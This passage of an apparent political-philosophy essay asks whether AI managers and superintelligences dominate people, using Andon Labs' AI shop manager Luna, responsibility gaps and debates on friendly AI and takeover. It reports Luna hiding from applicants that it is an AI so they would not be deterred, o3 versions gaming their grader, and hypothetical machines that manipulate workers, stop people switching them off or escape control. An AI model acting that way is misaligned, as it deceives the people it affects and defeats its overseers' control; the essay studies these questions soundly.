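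The dismissed worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and for months it gave only warnings and extra training. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and to consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that Luna first recommended a formal warning and then a dismissal. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

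Andon Labs could overrule Luna on anything. The lab was the staff's legal employer and guaranteed their pay, so that nobody's livelihood would depend on an AI's judgment alone. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, said the lab would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision. But he told Ynetnews that the lab had designed its oversight to let Luna show what it could do, not to steer it from moment to moment.

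Luna's power over the staff therefore varied from one matter to another. It could recommend a dismissal, but Andon Labs made the final decision. When setting shifts, it was more like a supervisor whose head office rarely questions its decisions. An employee who wanted Sundays off had to hope that Luna would agree, although Andon Labs could in principle have changed the rota.

Even if Petersson is right that a human boss would have fired the worker much sooner, that doesn't show the worker was free of Luna's power. The worker kept the job partly because Luna had forgotten its own policy, much as a slave may have options only because his owner is too lazy to interfere. Luna also ran the shop badly, losing the rota the day after opening and emailing every employee to ask someone to come in, but this matters little because plenty of human bosses are disorganised too.

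The clearest case of interference came during hiring. Luna sometimes told applicants it was an AI only if they asked. It said that disclosing this in a job listing would "likely deter good applicants before they even read the role". Pettit's definition of interference includes misrepresenting an option. Leaving out a fact about the job is milder than lying, but Luna did so because it expected the fact to change people's choices, which comes close to interfering on purpose.

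If the dismissed worker had a good excuse, they could complain to Andon Labs. Whether it would also make sense to complain to Luna depends on how closely an AI system resembles a company, since people complain to companies even though companies aren't human beings.

### Intentional and moral agents

List sees a close parallel between companies and AI systems. Both can be agents that pursue goals, neither is a human being, and both can greatly affect people's lives. He suggests that a company is a special case of AI whose hardware is social rather than electronic, with people following procedures in place of a robot's chips. The philosopher Kendy Hess made a similar connection in the title of a keynote, "Humans in the Noose: Organizational Structure as AI Technology", listed on the agenda of the Institute for Ethics in AI's 2025 Oxford workshop, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*.

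List is concerned with responsibility, so he distinguishes moral agents from merely intentional ones, such as dogs. A moral agent can also judge whether its choices are right or wrong and respond appropriately to those judgments. A company can do this if it has suitable procedures, such as an ethics committee whose findings affect what the company does. List's moral agent is close to what Pettit calls a personal agent.

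Moral agency is one of three conditions that List sets for being fit to be held responsible:

- *Moral agency*: the entity can make judgments about what is permissible and respond to them.
- *Knowledge*: it has the information it needs to judge its choices, or can reasonably get it.
- *Control*: it can choose between its options.

He thinks it is an empirical question whether a given company or AI system meets them. Nothing about electronic hardware rules it out.

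### Responsibility gaps

People want to hold companies and machines responsible because individuals sometimes can't bear all of the responsibility. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company that ran it, but the courts never held any individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster.

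List calls this a responsibility gap, using a definition from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A gap arises when an entity that can act, but that we don't treat as responsible, does something for which nobody else is fully responsible, although a normal human being who did it would have been. For example, a system for diagnosing cancer might miss a tumour even though its developer, the hospital and the regulator were all careful. List thinks people are responsible for what such a system does only to the extent that they knowingly operated it, authorised its use or designed it. Similarly, parents help shape their children, but we don't normally hold them responsible for what their adult children do.

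List accepts that a gap in responsibility doesn't by itself make anything responsible. When nobody is to blame for the damage a hurricane does, we don't blame the hurricane. So he proposes that where a lot is at stake, as in medicine, finance and war, regulators should permit an autonomous AI system only if the system is itself fit to be held responsible, or if some person or company takes on full responsibility for what it does. Otherwise firms could hand risky decisions to a machine and then blame the algorithm.

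*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published comment on List's paper, objects to both halves of the rule. A diagnostic system with no grasp of morality might still make far fewer mistakes than doctors. Banning it would lead to more deaths, and a regulator could instead test it and withdraw it if it became dangerous. The alternative, making someone else liable, seems unfair because nobody is fully responsible in these cases. Whoever takes on the liability has to pay for harm that isn't fully their fault, and that harm might be as great as the harm from a misdirected military strike.

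The comment adds that an AI system, unlike a company, has no obvious candidates for this role. Some of a company's members have agreed to answer for it, and its board can control it. The programmers of a system that goes on learning after its sale can neither fully predict its behaviour nor supervise it. For medical AI, the comment recommends no-fault insurance instead, which would compensate patients without requiring anyone to take the blame.

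A deeper objection is that there may be no gap to fill. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, argue that a bad event doesn't create a fixed amount of responsibility that somebody has to bear. Pettit had also warned that, if companies could not be responsible, people would set them up to escape blame. Bhargava and Velasquez reply that anyone who did this would already be to blame for it.

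The comment is persuasive about diagnostic software, which can be useful without being answerable. Insurance is a poorer solution for an AI manager, because it might compensate a worker the manager had treated badly but would leave the manager free to treat the next one the same way. The comment also assumes that AI able to reason is still largely hypothetical, which is no longer true. The Claude models in the incidents of 2026 could admit what they had done wrong, but it is doubtful whether such agents respond reliably to their own judgments, as List's first condition also requires.

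Closing every responsibility gap would not end domination, because these gaps arise only after something has gone wrong. An AI manager that passed List's test might never do wrong, but its staff would still depend on it choosing to treat them well.

### What answerability asks for

List's conditions help show what the disputed answerability condition adds to the other five. His knowledge condition overlaps with intentional interference, which already requires an agent to know what it is doing to people, and his control condition is close to discretion. That leaves moral agency as what answerability adds. If a dominator must be answerable, it must be able to understand the reasons people put to it and judge its own conduct by them, though it needn't be good at acting on them.

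The table-top robot and the benefits program cannot show whether this is necessary, because each also lacked discretion. In another hypothetical case, the warehouse company hands its staffing to an AI agent that predicts people very well but has no idea what anyone owes to anyone else. The agent learns that a worker looks after her mother on Sundays and is organising a petition. It predicts that she will drop the petition if it gives her Sunday shifts, and it can choose whether to do so according to its goals. When she reminds it that it promised her Sundays off, it treats the reminder as a sign that she might resign, and gives the day back only if replacing her would cost more than doing so.

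Lukes would deny that this agent has power over her, because it doesn't meet List's conditions for being held responsible. It can't recognise that it has broken a promise.

But unlike a volcano, the agent treats her according to what it believes about her, so she has reason to hide the petition and to seem contented. She has her Sundays only as long as the agent chooses not to take them. Her position therefore has every feature that republicans found objectionable in the slave's.

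A human example supports the same conclusion. Suppose a brain injury leaves a slave-owner knowing exactly what people want and fear, but unable to understand what it would mean to treat them unfairly. If a dominator had to be answerable, the injury would have ended his domination of his slaves. One could reply that they are now subject to whoever leaves him in charge, which is partly true in a society with slave laws. But on a remote estate where nobody else knows about the injury, they would still have to obey him and keep him happy.

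Humans who can threaten people can usually also understand their complaints, but these are different abilities. Threatening someone requires knowing what she wants, while understanding her complaint requires knowing what she thinks she is entitled to and being able to ask whether she is right.

Answerability seems more important for those who, like Kolodny, think the deeper evil is inferior rank. A master who looks down on a slave could have recognised him as an equal and has refused to. The staffing agent can't recognise anyone as an equal, so perhaps it can't look down on anyone either. That would be a good reason to require answerability for subordination. But intentional agency and the power to interfere at will seem to be enough for domination as Pettit defines it. If a dominator is not answerable, the people under it have to complain to the company that installed it or the state that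 allowed it.

### The people a company acts through

Companies and AI systems are least alike in what they are made of. List concedes in a footnote that human beings make up a group agent, whereas they typically only cause an AI system to exist and behave as it does. If director C, who thought the warehouse worker had not broken the safety rule, changes her mind, the company's position may change at once, because her vote is part of how the company forms its position. A developer who changes her mind about how an AI system should treat people has to retrain the system before it changes.

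Bhargava and Velasquez think the parallel with corporations is useless for settling whether AI systems can be responsible, because a corporation consists of agents and acts through them, while an AI system does not. They conclude that anyone who thinks AI systems can be responsible would do better to argue for it directly than by comparison with corporations.

List holds that it doesn't matter how an entity responds to reasons, provided that it does so as a whole. As far as answerability goes, this is a good answer to the objection that a company can respond to reasons only because its members can, whereas an AI system has no members. If a worker's argument leads an AI manager to see that a penalty was unfair and to withdraw it, it would be odd to insist that nobody had really heard her.

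The answer doesn't cover members' ability to refuse instructions. A company run by people needs several managers to punish a worker for her petition, and it would have to persuade them one at a time. Any of them might object, like the clerks whom benefits software replaces. AI agents can refuse too, but copies of the same model are likely to accept or refuse much the same instructions, so wording that persuades one copy may persuade a thousand.

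People can also work in an organisation without using their own judgment in any of its decisions. In June, according to The Next Web, two doctors visited Luna's shop to buy something while Luna was offline. The employee on duty could not take their money because nobody had authorised the staff to accept payment. The doctors exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, and the mugs they had ordered arrived broken.

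Andon Labs ran a similar trial in a Stockholm café, where the staff had slightly more influence. The café's AI manager, Mona, ordered 120 eggs although there was no stove, and suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the baristas pointed out that they would probably explode (Willison 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). The baristas later set up a "Hall of Shame", a shelf displaying Mona's strange purchases to customers. Correcting the organisation's belief about the eggs helped make it more rational, but gave the baristas no control over whom it hired. When the café needed a barista, the lead agent screened the applicants, interviewed them and made the offers by itself (Fortune 2026).

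### When software replaces the members

In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox considers organisations whose members include both people and AI agents. He begins with a scandal in Britain's National Health Service, which gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products despite knowing of the risk. Many individuals were at fault, but each one's share of the blame might be small, so he thinks we also need to blame the health service and the state. They can be blameworthy because they grasp moral matters through their members, just as Boeing builds planes through its members.

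An organisation that replaces some of its members with AI agents can keep its moral grasp, because the remaining people can supply it. But Storrs-Fox argues that a group is to blame for an act only if it could apply that grasp to the act, which requires human beings to play an appropriate part in bringing the act about. We can't avoid this problem by blaming the human members as a smaller group. They would often not be a group agent, just as a company's left-handed employees are not one, because they coordinate with one another only as part of the whole company.

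On this view, Andon Labs and Luna together could be to blame for an unfair dismissal, since people reviewed the dismissal. If Luna gave someone an unfair rota that no human looked at, the organisation might not be to blame at all. Storrs-Fox relies on the claim that current AI systems cannot grasp moral matters. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* similarly reports a majority view that present-day robots and AI agents are not moral agents. Storrs-Fox's claim is harder to defend for agents that can discuss a complaint intelligently, though someone who doubts that they mean what they say can still defend it.

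There is a further reason to think that answerability is not a condition of domination. If Storrs-Fox is right and a dominator also has to be answerable for what it does, then a company dominates its staff through the decisions that a person checks, but not through those it leaves entirely to software. It could then make its workers freer by removing the last person from the process, which is hard to believe.

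Suppose the warehouse company replaces its supervisors with AI agents, then its appeals panel, and finally its directors, while keeping its policies, records and contracts. Pettit requires a group agent to survive changes of staff, and the three basic conditions of agency don't require the new staff to be human. The payroll software was never a member of the company, because it only carried out other people's decisions. An AI agent that weighs cases and decides them on the company's behalf has a much better claim to be a member.

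The number of masters the workers have depends on how the AI agents divide the work. If several agents reach separate judgments and the company has procedures for reconciling them, the company is still a group agent. Fortune describes a different design at the Stockholm café, where a lead agent acts as chief executive and sub-agents handle purchasing, customers and logistics. If the lead agent settles everything, the company resembles a firm whose founder makes all the decisions. The lead agent is then the workers' master, and the company is not a second one.

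As long as the shareholders can replace the lead agent, they also have power over the workers. If they lost this ability, the workers would still be dominated, because an AI agent with discretion can choose to spare people, unlike the automata that Blunt's legislator left behind. The workers would also no longer have anyone above the agent to appeal to.

Storrs-Fox recommends that, as far as possible, AI agents act only as members of groups in which people have the right roles. This would make it easier to find someone to hold responsible, but it would protect the workers only if the people in those roles had to answer to the workers, or to a court or union that could overrule the company. At Luna's shop, the dismissal was reviewed by staff of the same company that had told Luna to reconsider the worker's future.

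## A superintelligence with fixed, friendly goals

A court or a union can protect people from an AI manager only while it can overrule the manager. Perhaps nobody could overrule a superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. Bostrom and others fear that AI could reach this level quickly if each generation of systems designed a slightly cleverer successor. Many people who share this fear work on how to make such a system friendly, so that it cares about human beings and keeps caring as it develops.

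Suppose someone builds a superintelligence whose fixed goal is for people to do well. It runs the power stations, hospitals and farms, and nobody can switch it off. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined computers in control and said, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow 2023) argues that we would be slaves even if the machine were friendly.

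### Why friendliness would not be enough

The argument extends the case of the kind master to a machine. It has six steps:

1. One party dominates another if it has a power to interfere in the other's choices that the other does not control.
2. A superintelligence would have the power to interfere in human choices.
3. Human beings could not control this power, because a superintelligence could outwit anyone who tried to limit it or take it away.
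4. Making the machine friendly would change what it wants to do with its power, but would not give us control.
5. So even a friendly superintelligence would dominate us.
6. Freedom is the absence of domination, so we would be unfree, and this is a strong reason to stop research that might produce such a machine.

The claim that nobody could control a superintelligence comes from Sparrow's opponents. They worry about whether the machine will be friendly because they expect it to be too clever to restrain, so they can't easily reject this step in Sparrow's argument.

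The claim that the machine would have a power to interfere, in Pettit's sense, assumes that the machine is an agent and that its own will would decide what happens to us. A flood has no such power because it is not an agent. Sparrow makes the same assumptions when he says we would be subject to the machine's whims.

Sparrow considers the objection that a friendly machine would interfere only for our good. He replies that a dictator who does only what is good for his people is still a dictator. A more promising suggestion is that the machine could be the executive and human beings the legislature. It would listen to our debates, ask what we want, and work out how to achieve it. Sparrow agrees that AI can be useful in this way. But he thinks a government's power is compatible with freedom only if the government justifies its actions in terms citizens accept, and if they can stop it when it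 fails to convince them, as a last resort by overthrowing it. A superintelligence might justify itself better than any government has, but we still couldn't overthrow it.

### If it could never want to hurt us

Some proposals for friendly AI ask for a guarantee that the machine would want to serve human interests from the start and would never want to change this about itself. Sparrow admits that such a machine pushes republican ideas about freedom to their limits. He first replies that the guarantee is not enough, because it would still be true that "if it wanted to 'eat' us, it could". To leave us free, the machine would have to be unable to act against us, presumably because its design prevented it from ever wanting to. He adds that it is unclear whether something with such hardwired limits on its desires would be an agent, and so whether it would be genuinely intelligent.

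His remark creates a dilemma for his own argument. If the machine could come to want to harm us, we live at its mercy, however kind it has been so far. If it could never want to, it seems to lack the discretion that a dominator needs, because it cannot decide whether to harm us. A friendly superintelligence would then not dominate us, and his argument would fail for the machine his opponents hope to build.

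Sparrow reasonably doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence. Developers can't yet reliably give even present-day models the goals they intend, as the experiments on versions of o3 that learned to please their grader showed. He adds that locking in a machine's goals would also lock in any mistake in them, so nobody could correct the machine if its idea of our interests differed from our own. These are good reasons not to rely on the guarantee, but they leave open whether a machine with one would dominate us.

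### Goals that could change

If the machine's goals can change, whether we are at its mercy depends on how they can change. A machine that reviews its goals every year in light of what it has learned might one day conclude that humans don't deserve its help. Such a machine is like the kind master, and people would be wise to stay on good terms with it.

A machine might never reconsider its aims, but a hardware fault could one day corrupt the part that stores them. People who live with such a machine are in danger too, but the fault would not be the machine's decision, and pleasing the machine would not make it less likely. The fault would give people a new master, but until it happened they would only be at risk of having one, like the worker between jobs. A kind slave-owner might also turn cruel because of a brain tumour, but her slaves are already unfree because she could turn cruel simply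 by deciding to.

Some engineers might also be able to rewrite the machine's goals whenever they like. Everyone else would then be at their mercy, even if the machine could never turn against anyone on its own.

### Whether a hardwired machine is an agent

Luck (2024) argues in *Freedom, AI and God* that hardwired limits are compatible with agency. Most people could not form a genuine desire to torture an innocent child for fun because something in their biology or psychology prevents it, yet they are still agents.

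Luck accepts that this is only one desire, and that Sparrow may be thinking of a machine that lacks many. Luck therefore turns to God as the philosopher Richard Swinburne conceives of him. Swinburne's God is omnipotent, omniscient and perfectly free, meaning that nothing non-rational influences what he does. Swinburne argues that such a God must be perfectly good, because an omniscient being knows which action is best and a perfectly free being always does what it believes is best. This God cannot have immoral or irrational desires, yet few people conclude that he is not an agent.

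Believers often say that God has free will as well as being an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Freedom* lists several common reasons for thinking so, among them that personhood and moral responsibility require free will. Anyone who accepts those reasons and thinks that God cannot want to do wrong must hold that a will can be free without being able to choose evil.

The example won't convince someone who finds this idea of God incoherent, but the table-top robot from the opening section supports the same conclusion without theology. Although the robot cannot want a cylinder to lie on its side, it is still an agent by List and Pettit's definition, which requires goals but not the ability to change them. So Luck is right about agency, though the remark about hardwired limits works better as a point about discretion, which the robot lacks.

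### A good character or a disability

On Pettit's view, a master's principles do not free her slaves, which seems to favour Sparrow. But as Simpson noted, Pettit makes an exception for an inner restraint that disables its owner as a phobia does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination uses the comparison of a deep-seated neurosis. So a fixed friendly goal leaves us unfree if it is like a good character, but may not if it is like a phobia.

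A superintelligence's restraint comes from its designers, who are outside it, but that doesn't settle whether the restraint is like an external check or like a slave-owner's gentle character. A slave-owner may be gentle because her parents brought her up that way, and they are outside her too, but her slaves are not free because of it.

It is more useful to ask whether the restraint keeps an agent from acting on a desire or from having the desire at all. A man who is terrified of dogs may badly want to set them on a trespasser, but his fear stops him. A good man could do it but doesn't want to. Under Kolodny's test for power, which Simpson used in his argument about the three masters, an agent has power if it would interfere if it wanted to and everyone else's will stayed the same. By this test, the good man and a friendly superintelligence have power, but the frightened man does not. Sparrow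 in effect applies this test when he says that a friendly superintelligence could eat us if it wanted to.

But the test gives odd results when applied to wants that a thing could never have. The benefits program could exempt a claimant if it wanted to, because only its own code prevents it, and the dead legislator's automata could let people out after dark if they wanted to. Yet neither has any discretion, since neither could come to want such a thing. So the test should cover only wants that the agent can form, and a machine with truly unalterable goals would then have no power to turn on us.

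This doesn't excuse the kind master, because no human being has an unalterable character. A machine that could never give way to malice or weakness of will would be new, and republicans have had little need to say what they think of one. Luck cites a passage in which Pettit wonders whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the republic he describes, though Luck says this may be just a figure of speech. Even if Pettit meant it literally, he was imagining creatures incorruptible enough to run a republic with all its checks, and it doesn't follow that incorruptible rulers could do without those checks.

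### What a fixed goal leaves undecided

A machine with fixed goals still has to decide what to do. Suppose its goal is that people's lives go well, and a town needs a reservoir that would flood a valley where forty families live. The machine cannot want to hurt the families, but it can either flood the valley or leave it alone, depending on whether it thinks the water will do more good than moving the families will do harm. The families have to wait for its decision, so they have good reason to send it their best speaker, and perhaps to exaggerate how much they love the valley.

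Sparrow predicts that people would pander to a superintelligence as dogs and cats work to please their owners, and he treats this as a sure sign of domination. Pandering would be pointless if the machine had nothing left to decide. The families have a reason to try because the fixed goal does not settle how the machine will decide their case.

Unlike the benefits program, which only applied a rule, the machine in the valley has to form a judgment. What happens to the families depends on that judgment, so they are subject to the machine's will, even though its will is always good. This holds even if only one decision is best given the machine's goal and beliefs, because the machine then lacks a choice only in the sense that an official with firm principles does.

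The designers might instead have built in an absolute prohibition, so that the machine could not force anyone out of their home for any reason. The prohibition would disable the machine much as a phobia does. The man who is terrified of dogs cannot set them on an attacker even to save his own child, and this machine could not drag a family out of a house that was about to collapse. A machine with a fixed friendly goal would use everything it had to get them out, so such a goal is more like a good character than a disability.

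Domination concerns particular choices, so a machine might have complete power over where reservoirs are built but none over whether people keep their homes or say what they think. A superintelligence whose prohibitions protected the basic liberties might therefore leave people much freer than Sparrow expects, though he would still doubt that anyone could ensure it obeyed them.

Even a prohibition needs interpreting. If the machine cuts off a family's electricity until they leave, it is unclear whether that counts as forcing them out, and if the machine decides, it regains some of its discretion. A limit on what an agent will knowingly do to people also depends on its judgment about whom it is affecting. Current models can get this wrong, as when Claude Mythos 5 decided that the people it was affecting were not real.

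### Whether some domination is acceptable

Luck also argues that it might not be so bad if a friendly superintelligence did dominate us. Everything Sparrow says against the machine seems to apply also to God. No one can control God, overthrow him or look him in the eye as an equal. So anyone Sparrow persuades should want God not to exist. Luck expects many people to resist this conclusion, including some who don't believe in God but would like him to exist. They then have to reject one of Sparrow's premises, and Luck suggests rejecting the assumption that we should want to be completely free.

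Luck supports this with two imaginary futures. In both, a friendly superintelligence helps people to transform themselves, and they become decadent and fearful. To protect their life of luxury, they decide to attack any alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or might soon build one. In the first future, the machine cannot act against human interests, and humans destroy or dominate all sentient life. In the second, the machine is able to act against those interests and stops the attacks. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, although the machine in it dominates humanity, and concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much freedom as we can have under a dominator that interferes only when it is right to.

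Luck uses parents as an everyday example to show that domination is sometimes permissible. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should keep some power to interfere arbitrarily with their children, because removing all of it would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need. Luck doesn't claim that adults are like children.

None of this suggests that the machine would not dominate us, since a machine that can overrule us whenever it judges this right has plenty of discretion. The example of the two futures shows that something should stop the attack, but Luck also needs it to show that whatever stops the attack should have uncontrolled power. While they were still decent, people could have told the machine to stop them if they ever planned such a war, like the drinker who gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet. The machine would then have interfered on their terms,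 without dominating them.

This solution wouldn't cover their descendants, who gave no such instruction, or crimes nobody foresaw, so Luck's claim keeps some force. The comparison with parents is less helpful, because children usually grow up and escape their parents' power, while people living under a superintelligence could never outgrow it. Luck is also not confident that a friendly superintelligence would interfere only for the right reasons.

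### The paperclip maximiser

A machine with fixed goals need not be friendly. In Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, people build a superintelligence to make paperclips, and it uses the people as raw material. It does this because it pursues the goal they gave it without limit, not out of malice.

The paperclip maximiser easily meets the first three conditions for a dominator. It has to represent ore deposits, factories and electricity supplies accurately. Its goal never changes, and its beliefs and actions fit together better than those of any person or company. The goal seems stupid, but List and Pettit's standards of rationality do not rule out worthless goals.

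The maximiser can also interfere with people on purpose. Before it is strong enough to ignore them, it has to work out who might try to switch it off and how to stop them. It is harder to show that it has discretion, because its goal rules out sparing us for our own sake, just as a friendly machine's goals rule out wanting to hurt us. But while it still needs people, what it does to each of them depends on its judgment. Suppose it lets an engineer at one of its power stations keep her garden because it has found that contented engineers make fewer mistakes. The machine is still her master, because she keeps the garden only as long as it finds this useful, and so she had better seem contented.

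Years later, robots do her job and nobody can threaten the machine. If it would now judge it better to dig up her garden for iron whatever the situation, its judgment no longer makes any difference to her. She can't please it or bargain with it, and it has become more like a rising tide than a slave-owner. In this respect it is less of a master to her than before, although she is far worse off.

The superintelligence will not be moved by the engineer's complaint, though it may understand her perfectly well. The staffing agent imagined in the last section had no idea what people owe each other, but a superintelligence could hardly be so ignorant. It could predict her complaint word for word, say which moral principles support it, and write a better version, but it would not treat any of this as a reason to stop.

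Whether the machine dominates her while it still needs her therefore depends on what answerability means and whether a dominator must have it. The machine dominates her under Pettit's definition, which doesn't require a dominator to be answerable. It also dominates her if answerability requires only understanding complaints. But if a dominator must also be able to guide its conduct by moral judgments, as List requires of anything we hold responsible, the machine doesn't dominate her, and she can complain only about the people who built it. This conclusion is as hard to accept here as it was for the staffing agent.

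The political theorist Rainer Forst nearly reverses the requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that people have a right to offer and receive justifications as equals, and that to dominate them is to shut them out of that exchange, for example by threatening violence. On this view, the machine's indifference to the engineer's reasons helps make it a dominator. But Forst also defines power as the capacity to motivate people to think or do what they otherwise would not. The machine has this power over her while it rewards or threatens her. If it simply dug up her garden one night, it would use force on her property without motivating her to do anything.

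The friendly superintelligence would understand complaints, care about them and often act on them, so it would count as answerable on any of these views. Even if only answerable agents can dominate people, that requirement doesn't rule out domination by the superintelligence.

### Power over people and power to do things

The difference between motivating the engineer and digging up her garden resembles Bales's (2024) distinction between two kinds of power in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*. Roughly, you have power over someone if you can get them to do things they would not otherwise do. You have power to do things if you have a wide range of actions open to you, for example because you have money, energy or useful machines.

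Bales uses the distinction to rebut a simple argument for expecting AI to disempower humanity. The argument is that AI systems will seek power because it is useful for almost any goal, and that whatever empowers one party disempowers another. But the power that is useful for almost any goal is the power to do things, and one party can gain it without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich, and other people gain years in which to do what they want. Domination, by which Bales means illegitimate power over another party, does leave that party worse off by definition.

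Machines might still seek power over people, either to use their labour or to prevent them from interfering. Bales points out that both motives apply only to machines of middling ability. A weak system could not control us, and an extremely strong one would have little use for our work and little need to guard against us. Bales leaves open whether there is a "Goldilocks zone" in between, where a system can control people and has a reason to. Even there, it might do better to trade with them, as countries often do better by trading than by going to war.

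That analysis concerns machines that actively use their power over people. Bales accepts that systems in control of armies and economies would plausibly dominate people in Pettit's sense even if they never used that power. A superintelligence with no interest in human beings would dominate them as a lazy slave-owner dominates his slaves, provided it could interfere whenever it chose.

People can also lose a great deal without anyone controlling them. Bales calls it incapacitation when AI undermines people's power to build a decent life, and disenfranchisement when humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops. Both are most likely if a machine's goals have no limit in time or scale, because such goals give it a reason to acquire every resource it can. As the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky put it, such a machine would neither love nor hate you, but could use your atoms for something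 else.

Suppose a program that runs a mine represents rock and water in great detail but does not represent people at all. It drains the groundwater, the wells in the next valley dry up, and the farmers there lose their living and have to leave. The program had the power to do this, but it did not dominate the farmers because it did not represent them, so they should take their complaint to the mine's owner.

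A superintelligence that drained the same water would know whose wells would fail. Like the factory owner who approves 300 job cuts to save money, it might not care about the farmers or want them to do anything in particular. But it would knowingly take away their option of staying, and if it could have judged it better to dig somewhere else, it would also have discretion. So an agent can dominate people without giving them orders. Unlike the mining program, the superintelligence understands what it is doing to the farmers and can decide whether to do it.

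Bales also imagines a future in which human beings keep most of the Earth and machines take the rest of the galaxy. People might live well, but they would have no say in most of what civilisation became. Whether they were free on Earth would depend on why the machines had left it to them, and Bales suggests two possible reasons. If the machines had some concern for human beings, people would hold the Earth by the machines' permission, as a slave with a kind master has options only because his master allows them. If the machines feared human weapons, people would have an external check on the machines' power.

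Armed deterrence is a risky way to protect freedom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andreas Schmidt argues that two evenly matched gunslingers dominate each other, because either can kill the other by drawing first. Bales is thinking of weapons that would survive a first strike, so that neither side could attack without facing retaliation. That is closer to the way criminal law protects people from their neighbours. But deterrence would work only against machines that human weapons could still harm, and Sparrow's superintelligence would presumably have found a way to disarm us.
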